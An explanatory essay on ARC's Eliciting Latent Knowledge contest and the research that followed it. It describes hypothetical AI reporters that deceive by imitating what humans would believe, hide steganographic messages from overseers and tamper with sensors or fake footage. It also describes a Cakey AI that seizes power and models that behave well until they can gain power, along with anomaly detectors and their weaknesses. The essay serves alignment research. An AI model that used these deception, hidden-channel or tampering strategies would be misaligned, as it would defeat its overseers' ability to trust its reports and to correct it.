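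ARC's rulings were sometimes hard for outsiders to follow. One proposal required the AI to build a much smaller model that answered questions as well as possible. The proposer hoped that a small model would be bad at imitating a larger mind's reasoning and better at translating concepts. ARC considered this proposal covered by existing counterexamples, but in the discussion it explained only why it had rejected the same person's other proposal, which would have forced the AI to use human-friendly concepts.

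### A reporter that helps a second AI

Random answers vary but are hard to use, so many entrants tried to reward *useful* answers. ARC lists sixteen people or teams under this approach, more than under all the other winning approaches combined. Most proposed training a second AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the guesses improve. Others would have the second AI predict future observations, tamper with sensors or defend them. If the second AI has limited computing power, a random-seed reporter should do badly, because inferring the predictor's state from the reporter's answers could be very hard.

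Replacing the second AI with a person doesn't work. A person trying to predict the next video gets more help from a human simulator, whose answers describe a world that works the way the person expects.

ARC's easy counterexample uses steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent one). "The diamond is safe" and "Nobody has taken the diamond" mean much the same to a person, but the two AIs could treat them as 1 and 0. Twenty such choices can distinguish more than a million states of the predictor. A reporter could also hide a message in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. If the true answer to each of 100 unrelated questions is "yes" 90% of the time, honest answers carry about 47 bits of information, while answers chosen to spell out a message can carry 100.

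ARC thought these channels were essentially always available, so proposals that failed this way got only an honorable mention. Stronger entries stripped out variations in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. They also checked answers against one another, so the reporter couldn't invent each one separately.

Against these, the breaker imagined a reporter that encodes its message by choosing an entire possible world to describe. The footage leaves many facts open, and the reporter can fill them in however it likes as long as the story is coherent. ARC's simplest example of such a fact was what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A trainer can avoid questions about the moon, but the reporter is meant to answer questions about tampering. If people think tampering is possible, the footage leaves much more open, and the reporter can encode part of the message even in its answer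 about whether anyone has tampered.

ARC admitted that it might not be possible to hide a message in a coherent world with a manageable amount of computation. Its counterexamples assume that it is possible, which ARC called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". That description seems fair, because the reporter must search for a world that both fits the checks and encodes the message, whereas hiding a message in wording requires only a code that the two AIs agree on, and training rewards both of them for finding one.

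One entrant hoped to make this harder still by training several reporters and having each work from another's notes, since the reporters would probably develop different codes. The entrant expected them to settle on a shared code eventually, but with more difficulty.

### A reporter that gives similar answers in similar worlds

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round, and is the only entrant ARC lists under continuity. ARC illustrated continuity with a thief who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched diamond. His first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about 0.004 seconds and the tenth about 0.002. If the camera records a frame every 0.003 seconds, the ninth attempt is too slow to fit between two frames, but the tenth can fit and leave no trace.

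As with the two break-ins that motivated ARC's consistency check, the direct translator's answers barely change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, while the human simulator's jump from "stolen" to "safe". The simulator infers the state of the world from the footage, so a tiny change in the footage can change which explanation fits best.

The consistency check relied on people to notice that two situations were nearly alike. With a continuity penalty, the trainer instead finds two situations that produce nearly equal activations in the predictor, and penalizes the reporter if its answers about them differ a lot. The questions could be about things that people expect to vary smoothly, such as the positions of objects.

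The breaker answered with a predictor that stores its knowledge as a set of sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the text, but the new sentence describes a very different world. An honest reporter's answers therefore jump between neighboring states of this predictor, while it may be easier for a human simulator to change its answers gradually.

A trainer could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, such as one where small internal changes cause only small changes in the sensor readings. ARC doubted that such a representation always exists. Even if it does, tests for smoothness can fail because the world isn't smooth. A ball with slightly more momentum can go over a ridge instead of rolling back, so a small difference now becomes a large one a few seconds later.

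This assumption is plausible, since language is made of discrete words and a diamond is normally either in the vault or not. But the penalty fails only if the translator's answers jump more than the simulator's over the pairs the trainer compares. ARC said it had not found a definition of continuity on which the translator reliably does better. It didn't estimate how the two would compare inside a trained network.

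### A chain of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to train a sequence of reporters. The trainer builds predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more complex than the one before, with matching reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N, instead of attaching a reporter to one enormous predictor. The trainer then penalizes the difference between each reporter and the next.

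For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, so the first reporter, R₁, should be honest. At each later step, training can either update the translator or switch to a human simulator. Suppose each update takes 1 million bits and the switch takes 10 million. After 100 steps the translator may have grown to 100 million bits, so an ordinary simplicity penalty would favor the simulator. But each update takes a tenth as many bits as the switch, so a penalty on changes keeps the reporter honest.

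ARC connected this proposal to an optimistic view that it considered common among machine-learning researchers. On that view, developers can train a system to be honest early on, and it will stay honest because that requires a smaller update than becoming dishonest.

The breaker replied that a predictor may acquire a completely different way of predicting, which ARC calls a mode. In the Game of Life, for example, one mode tracks cells and another tracks gliders, and there may be no useful halfway point between them. A growing predictor could take 99% of its forecast from the old mode and 1% from a new one, then gradually rely more on the new one. Its forecasts would change smoothly, but an honest reporter would need a complete translation of the new mode as soon as it appeared. If that translation took 15 million bits and a human simulator took 10 million, adding the simulator would be the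 smaller change. The resulting reporter might translate the information in the old mode and imitate a human about the rest.

A builder could hope that the predictor itself needs to connect its modes. A predictor that follows gliders in quiet regions and cells in busy ones must convert between them, and a reporter might reuse that conversion. ARC replied that it was already considering cases in which translation is more complex than either mode, and that it was easy to assume also that the predictor would gain more from improving the new mode than from learning to convert. This last assumption is in addition to the one that won the entrants their prizes.

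ARC offered no evidence about how often growing networks acquire separate modes, and the contest didn't require any. The counterexample is a serious difficulty for the optimistic view if large models learn in jumps, but honest reporting should be easier to carry forward if they mostly extend what they already have. Even in ARC's story, the mixed reporter still translates the old mode honestly, but the owner loses the diamond when only the new mode recognizes the attack.

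### Borderline awards

Entrants also proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter can read, hoping to leave out what a human simulator needs. ARC replied that if the reporter can choose what to read, it can take much the same shortcut that defeated the penalty on downstream variables. Because the details differed, ARC called this "not technically the same counterexample" and found it ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. The judges seldom had to settle the question, because most of the entries had other components that required a more complicated counterexample.

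ARC's counterexample depends on how the trainer limits the activations a reporter may read. If the trainer fixes in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question, ARC can imagine a predictor that keeps a running list of claims and stores each one wherever there is room, so an honest reporter can't find the answer. If the trainer instead gives each reporter a random selection, hoping that some selections allow only translation, ARC supposes that simulation needs far fewer activations than translation does. Nearly every selection that allows translation then also allows simulation.

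ARC was less sure of its reply to proposals that used compression. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state into a short summary before the reporter sees it. The summary would need to contain enough information to answer many questions, but not the detail a reporter needs to guess what people will think.

ARC's counterexample is a compressor that does the human simulation itself. It calculates how probable a person would find each possible set of answers and gives the most likely sets the shortest codes. If a person is 99.9% sure that the diamond is safe, an ideal code for "safe" takes about 0.001 bits on average and one for "not safe" takes about 10. The resulting summary leaves out everything that means nothing to people and reproduces their mistakes.

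The most direct way to build the code is to list every possible world, which for 100 yes-or-no questions means about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. ARC said it wasn't clear that the counterexample was computationally feasible, and granted that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". Some settings allow an approximation that takes little compute, but ARC counted this as a further pessimistic assumption. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. Of all the contest's counterexamples, ARC was most openly unsure whether this one's imagined reporter could exist.

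The most elaborate counterexample was to Abram Demski's proposal, which uses the reporter to run experiments inside the predictor. A person asks what would follow if the reporter's answer had been different, for example if the diamond had been stolen. The trainer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, reruns the later computation and asks further questions. A person then judges whether the answers are consistent with each other.

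The breaker imagines a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the computation, the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter imitates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the experiment and imitates a human reasoning about that hypothetical case. Altering the signal is a smaller change than moving the diamond, so the trainer's search will select it, and the answers will sound sensible. It is hard to see how a reporter would develop this behavior by chance, but the breaker argues that training rewards exactly this behavior, which is the "get what you train for" move.

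ARC said that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls in awarding prizes, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had surely made plenty of mistakes it had no time to correct. It also warned that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### The dispute over hypothetical sensors

The tampering assumptions on the Alignment Research Center's list had come up earlier in its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. There, Christiano replied to ideas from Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Kumar and Maxwell for catching tampering. They hoped that extra sensors or experiments would expose it, or that hidden tampering would resemble tampering that people can see. Christiano said these hopes might hold in practice. He claimed only that his failure stories were possible, and said he was not trying to find the most probable failures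 or estimate their probability.

One idea was to have another AI propose an experiment that would reveal a problem. For instance, it could show the owner how to build an x-ray machine, which would find the vault empty. Christiano replied that the tampering might already have reached every instrument and actuator the experiment needs. The AI could also propose an experiment that tampers with the sensors and makes a normal vault look suspicious.

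The owner could look for a short route to an alarm, on the theory that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new tampering. Christiano gave a formula under which this fails. If an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, undoing the work takes N steps. Tampering that took 200 steps can be undone in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to undo, which is longer than the 110 steps needed for a small fake from scratch, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than an untouched one.

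The owner might also compare a plan with similar plans that produce visible tampering. Christiano imagined an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one action stops the AI, so no similar plan produces visible tampering. An ordinary planner would have no reason to install such a device, but if an owner rejects every plan that resembles visible tampering, the remaining plans will include any that fail this way when changed. Christiano's more realistic version was an environment so chaotic that a small early change alters which later actions are possible.

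Maxwell had developed the idea of using sensors furthest. He suggested describing a camera's placement with six numbers, three for its position and three for the direction it faces. The trainer would repeatedly install a camera in a random placement, record its view and train the model to predict the recording from the six numbers and the planned actions. The owner could then ask the model for the view from anywhere, including behind the thief's screen. For instruments that nobody can build, a written description would replace the numbers. He also suggested searching for a "pivotal" sensor, one whose predicted reading would change a person's verdict from "protected" to "stolen".

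Christiano worried that if a capable model learned to notice which sensors exist, it might treat a description of an absent sensor as evidence that someone had entered false data, and predict whatever would follow from that. In training, every description refers to a sensor that someone installed. He thought this might be the most natural behavior for a model that understands the world well, since the intended answer requires reasoning about a situation that never occurred.

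He also worried that sensors might not help at all. Tiny machines could replace everything in the room with copies that behave correctly, including an egg that makes the right sound and spills yolk when it breaks. More realistically, the AI could look for sensors and tamper with any it finds. If it would also have tampered with an extra camera, the corrupted picture may be the correct prediction of what that camera would have shown.

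Maxwell replied that trainers control the data. They could record a camera's sweep of the vault with no microphone in place, install a microphone, and train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the earlier sweep. A model that predicts silence whenever the camera shows no microphone would score badly. Trainers could also let a robot arm damage a microphone, replace it with an identical new one, and splice the recordings together as if the damage had never happened.

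ARC responded that a model trained on such recordings might learn to predict the process that produced them. Asking what an ideal sensor would show seemed to run into the same problem as asking what is really going on. Hiding whole kinds of sensor from the model was a real change to the proposal, but it looked difficult, because a model could hardly learn much about human civilization without learning that people can build microphones.

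Another prize winner answered Christiano's hypothetical-sensor worries point by point in the contest discussion:

- **Sensors that don't exist.** A separate AI would write instructions for building each sensor, and the predictor would forecast a world in which someone follows them. Testing a design in known situations should be much easier than solving ELK.
- **Which sensors to build.** The ways to measure things are many but probably finite, since sensors differ in a few respects such as wavelength, strength, spacing and direction. AI could help people cover them in advance.
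- **Dangers made of many small facts.** The predictor could also forecast the result of a prod, such as a bystander walking into the room.
- **Readings that nobody can interpret.** An AI called the "terrifier" would choose the sensors most likely to make people reject the plan, and explain them in under five pages for a committee to check.
- **The tiny machines.** Some small sensor should detect them before they are all active and have destroyed it.

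The building instructions answer Christiano's concern about absent sensors, because in the forecast somebody builds them. But the plan can also reach any sensor built there, so the sensor's usefulness depends on whether it detects the plan before the plan corrupts it. The entrant's point about early detection is good against machines that must spread before they can hide, but weaker against an AI that corrupts instruments as people build them.

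The terrifier can also raise false alarms. If it can choose among a million combinations of sensors, and one in 100,000 would make a harmless plan look dangerous, it has about ten false alarms to choose from. The committee would have to recognize each of them as false, which may require the understanding people lacked in the first place.

The entrant asked for a specific example of harm that no small set of futuristic sensors could detect at any scale. Christiano had instead put the burden on the builder to show that such harm is impossible. Nobody replied to the entrant's rebuttal in the contest discussion.

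## Was any defeated proposal revived?

A strategy that lost the builder-breaker game could be revived in three ways. ARC could decide that the counterexample was unrealistic and withdraw it, or someone could repair the strategy so that the counterexample no longer worked. Developers could also use the strategy anyway, accepting that it fails in the worst case.

| Kind of revival | What happened |
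|---|---|
| ARC withdrew the counterexample as unrealistic | No documented case |
| A repaired strategy beat the old counterexample | ARC sketched several repairs but did not show that any of them worked |
| People used the strategy although it fails in the worst case | ARC planned to if it had to, and researchers built benchmarks on which such methods can be tested |

### No counterexample was withdrawn

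Neither the 2021 report nor ARC's later accounts of its research withdraw a counterexample as unrealistic. In the closest case, which predates the report, Christiano gave up his story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom because it was impossible, then replaced it with a possible version.

This is weak evidence that the counterexamples were realistic. ARC only required them to be possible, so it had no reason to withdraw one for being unlikely. Christiano and colleagues did write that if ELK has a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

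ARC still takes extreme cases seriously. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, considers a neural network whose weights someone has deliberately scrambled. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its behavior. Inspecting a finished model scrambled this way would be hopeless. The scrambled human simulator that defeated several contest entries relied on the same idea. ARC plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

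Christiano eventually gave a probability for something close to the worst case. In 2026 he guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. This estimate covers every way those methods could fail, so we can infer little from it about any particular counterexample. It suggests he thought simpler methods would probably be enough in principle, though he also thought AI could still take over if developers applied them badly.

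### Learning the tricks and throwing them away

The repairs are in the appendices to ARC's report, which describe the approaches ARC found most promising. ARC had no clear counterexamples to these approaches, partly because they were less concrete than the strategies it had rejected.

One repair combines two defeated strategies, imitative generalization and the penalties on computation. It starts from the shortcut reporter, which contained an honest translator but answered "safe" as soon as it could predict that people would *believe* the diamond was safe.

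If the trainers knew the shortcut in advance, they could use this against it:

1. Write the shortcut down and hold it fixed.
2. Search for a translator that scores as well as possible when combined with it.
3. Remove the shortcut and use the translator alone.

The search in step 2 wouldn't select a human simulator, since by assumption the best strategy includes honest translation. But trainers won't usually know the shortcuts, which depend on the predictor, the data and the way people think. ARC therefore proposed asking a person with AI help to play the training game as well as possible, and using imitative generalization to find the information that helps them most. That information should include the translator along with any tricks. The same person would then use it to give honest answers instead of high-scoring ones.

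This avoids part of what defeated imitative generalization earlier. People would be learning how to answer questions about diamonds, so they would be less likely to end up with a model that has no diamonds in it. The other difficulty is that the method still has to find tricks at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. ARC thought human knowledge might give the method an advantage, but writing every trick in a form that a person can use may take more computation than building it straight into a network. The breaker could reasonably object, as before, that predicting takes less computation than explaining.

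ARC also kept imitative generalization in its larger plan for alignment, although it had rejected the strategy as a solution to ELK. ARC imagines an AI called Cakey, trained to bake delicious cakes, that eventually seizes power and forces people to give every cake a perfect score. To get Cakey's skills without its goals, ARC would search for instructions that let people bake equally good cakes with AI help. The main weakness of this strategy is that the best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". ELK would translate the simulation so that people could use it to judge whether a plan leaves everyone safe.

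### Describing a diamond by a few facts

Another repair concerns the penalty on reporters that work with too many predictors. That penalty failed in the earlier invented example because a simulator that memorized a small predictor needed 15 million bits, while the translator needed 30 million.

ARC's idea was to store only part of the translator and let a search fill in the rest. If the predictor represents the world in quarks, the reporter can store a short description of a diamond, as an arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, instead of the full arrangement. It can then search the predictor for an arrangement that fits everything people know about diamonds. If a few of those facts are enough to identify the right arrangement, the others can be used to check it. If 6 million bits were enough to start the search, the honest reporter would be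 9 million bits shorter than the memorizing simulator.

This repair should work best when the predictor is simple, which is the case that defeated the original penalty. ARC thought combining the two might make the predictor and an honest reporter together simpler than the predictor and a human simulator.

A human simulator also fits everything people know about diamonds, so the search will return it unless the stored part rules it out. A trainer could use machine learning to find a description that does this, but ARC wasn't sure that one exists. The repair moves the doubt from the penalties to the description, and the breaker can still answer that the right description isn't available.

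### Asking why the answers are consistent

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11, and any good reporter's answers will fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor itself links the two facts. In the simplest case, one neuron stands for the diamond at minute 10, another for the diamond at minute 11, and a strong connection joins them. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

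ARC suggested several ways to use this difference. Training could prefer reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, or one that depends on the predictor rather than on the reporter. The most ambitious version treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the human's concepts to the predictor's. The trainer would compute

strength of evidence = P(finding this reason if H is true) / P(finding this reason with a random reporter)

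and accept the reporter if the result outweighs the initial improbability of H. For example, suppose the initial odds that a reporter is right are one to a million. If its reason for being consistent is a billion times more likely under H, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor. A human simulator's consistency comes from its own search, which would produce consistent answers whether or not it had matched the concepts correctly. The ratio is then close to 1, and the odds hardly change.

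The proposal would answer the counterexample to consistency checks, since a reporter that cheats on them is consistent for the wrong reason. But ARC admitted that the proposal was "pretty vague" and that it had no good account of what a reason is. Without one, the builder cannot turn the proposal into a definite training method for the breaker to attack.

### Using imperfect methods in practice

ARC expected a best-guess method to use many of the ideas in its report, including those it had broken. Besides training many reporters and listening to any alarm, Christiano and colleagues described how they would vary the reporters:

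- **Penalties.** Some reporters would have the penalty on late information. Others would combine the penalties on size, on speed and on working with too many predictors. ARC would also add the strongest consistency checks it could find, and imitative generalization if it could be made to work.
- **Questions.** Highly skilled people would write questions that are easy for anyone who knows what happened but take a lot of computation to answer from the footage. ARC had no general recipe for these.
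- **Labels.** Some reporters would learn from a small amount of extremely careful data, and others from data chosen to be as hard as possible for a dishonest reporter.
- **Secrecy.** Some of the data would stay hidden from the predictor, so that it could not be sure what the human judges were able to detect.

AI assistants would also help people understand as much as possible, which revives the strategy that ARC had rejected because it needed too much computation. A method can help in this plan even if it catches only some bad reporters. This is the clearest revival of the defeated strategies, but the plan was for an emergency, and ARC didn't report carrying it out.

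Other researchers made the underlying problem testable. *Measurement tampering* means making the measurements look good without producing the outcome they are supposed to track, as when the SmartVault fakes its own footage. A useful test needs cases in which every measurement looks good but the experimenter knows whether the outcome was real, and can therefore score a detector's answers.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends testing new methods for controlling how models generalize on such cases, along with methods that look inside models without using labels, such as Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for truth through consistency. The paper argues that people can do much of this work with current AI systems, and that inventing a detection method takes less specialist knowledge than building a good benchmark.

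It also proposes training a *policy*, a model that chooses actions, and measuring success more directly. This would make the test much more like the SmartVault, because a policy rewarded for good-looking measurements may learn to produce the rare cases that a detector misses. A high score on a fixed benchmark is therefore good evidence that the model contains the information, but weaker evidence that a detector would keep working in use.

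### What ARC expected, and what followed

The researchers behind the report disagreed about the prospects of solving ELK. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the group's view of the problem. The group was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what made the problem hard.

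ARC was much less sure how much progress it had made, and couldn't tell whether the mismatch between human and AI concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The rest would come mainly from predictors that do their own learning or planning. If a predictor trains a smaller model while making a forecast, that inner model may have knowledge that the outer reporter can't read. To report it honestly, the reporter would have to solve ELK again for the inner model. A dishonest reporter could train an inner reporter to say what people would say.

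Nobody found a worst-case solution in 2022. Nobody won the contest's largest prize, and by December ARC was looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output, using gliders as its test case. It is debatable whether this was the major progress Christiano had in mind. ARC's view of the problem had changed, but the new approach grew out of the idea about reasons in the 2021 report, and ARC had no working algorithm for it. The other forecast is still unresolved, since nobody has solved worst-case ELK or shown that it can't be solved.

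### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The new approach does without a reporter. It asks whether a model's output came about for the usual reason, and ARC called it *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In the SmartVault it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond and nobody could have tampered with it.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why it keeps forecasting a diamond on camera. In these cases, the explanation runs through the diamond staying in the room.
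3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.
4. Reject the plan if it doesn't.

The method doesn't train a model to answer questions, so there is no risk of getting a human simulator. It only has to detect when a forecast of a safe-looking diamond starts to depend on something different, such as a recording, and it can do this without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

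To make this precise, ARC needed a definition of an explanation. Filan (2023), in an interview with Mark Xu, links the project to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which Xu co-wrote. The paper is about *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The earlier Game of Life estimate was a heuristic argument that left out one connection, the glider. ARC hoped a formal theory of such arguments would define what a mechanism is, and therefore what counts as an anomaly.

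ARC also worked on an easier version called *safe distillation*, in which a developer trains a fast model to give the same answers as a slow, trustworthy one. The task is to detect anomalies in the fast model without running the slow one. In this version, an anomaly at least has a clear definition, which is an answer that differs from the one the slow model would have given.

### Matolcsi's objections

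David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans. He published his objections in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC supported the project and announced the series on its site.

Matolcsi's main objection to anomaly detection is that harmless events can be unusual too. Suppose no case in the training data involves tiny robots. A thief sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the SmartVault builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's. The diamond is safe, but not for any reason in the original explanation. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as normal and still flag a faked video. He expected false alarms even when a thief used a different kind of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. He doubted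 that anyone could settle this disagreement without an algorithm to argue about.

ARC's proposed answer was that tampering is fragile. If someone removes some steps from an honest plan, the diamond may be lost, but the cameras will still agree about whether it is there, whereas half-finished tampering can make the cameras disagree.

| Plan | With every step | With some steps removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
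| Lock the doors and stop the thief | Both cameras show the diamond | Both show an empty pedestal | Honest |
| Take the diamond and fake both cameras | Both show the diamond | One shows the diamond, the other an empty pedestal | Tampering |
| Stop a thief who is also trying to fake both cameras | Both show the diamond | One shows a fake diamond, the other an empty pedestal | Tampering (wrong) |

The last row was one of Matolcsi's objections, and ARC had no answer to it. He also pointed out that an AI might tamper by hiring people or building another AI, and carrying out only half of such a plan may not leave a visible contradiction. There are also about 10¹⁵ ways to remove steps from a 50-step plan, though he thought a clever search could probably handle that. He considered the idea itself promising but couldn't see what ARC's theory of explanations added to it.

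For safe distillation, he imagined a strong chess network as the fast model and an exhaustive search of every possible game as the slow one. The two often choose the same move, but it is hard to see which parts of the network would correspond to parts of the search. Without that correspondence, nobody knows how to tell a deliberate bad move from an ordinary one.

Anomaly detection may also miss a model that behaves well during training only because this helps it gain power later. When the model turns on its owners, it may do so for the same reason that it behaved well.

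These objections differ from the complaint that ARC's original counterexamples were far-fetched, because Matolcsi was now offering counterexamples to ARC's own method, and some of them, such as the thief with a new drill, are quite ordinary. By working to a worst-case standard, ARC had arrived at a method that was safer in theory against strange AIs but might constantly raise alarms in a normal building.

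### ARC's agenda in 2026

Matolcsi's first post raises a more basic difficulty, deciding which facts need an explanation. A language model has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and this fact has no deeper explanation within the model. But if ARC accepts some facts without explanation, it needs a reason not to accept "the model always behaves well" too, since a deceptive model could then go undetected.

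A researcher who had returned to ARC answered this in the 2026 discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had previously been willing to accept some facts about pure computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now intended to explain everything about a model's computation. It would accept unexplained facts only about the outside world that produces the data, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few bits to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not adopt it.

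The reply also changed what an explanation is. ARC now writes

G_m(X | π)

for an estimate of some quantity X, given an explanation π and an amount of computation m. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters that helps to answer typical questions about the network. ARC would build it up during training, so nobody would have to decide beforehand which behavior deserves explaining. The researcher called these answers bolder and easier to prove wrong than the earlier ones, and acknowledged that they moved the difficulty to earlier steps of the plan. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

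ARC had meanwhile chosen a more concrete goal, which was to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). If a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a developer who tests it on a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An estimate based on the network's structure might still reveal the danger.

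ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never relies on unseen behavior resembling the behavior already seen. ARC's 2026 overview gives the example of a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest, whose average over the first 2³⁰ numbers is to be estimated. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked values as canceling out unless there is a reason they shouldn't, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004. Training a reporter on easy questions and trusting it on hard ones relies on the kind of assumption that this definition rules out.

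So far ARC has had the most success with random networks, which haven't learned anything and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a simple kind of random network without running it. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

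Outside opinion is divided. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that tested its assumptions alongside other work on understanding networks. The reply called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda so far. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* is a partial retraction by a vocal critic who had spent about three months at ARC.

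Christiano has also rejoined ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that he would spend the next six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

Anomaly detection has become optional in this plan. According to ARC's overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. The author can't say how anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

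The question behind ELK is still part of ARC's agenda. An aligned AI must make the world good by its user's eventual judgment, not just lead the user to judge it favorably. The overview treats distinguishing the two as a real technical problem, and its author considers work on what to align an AI *to* the most neglected part of the agenda.
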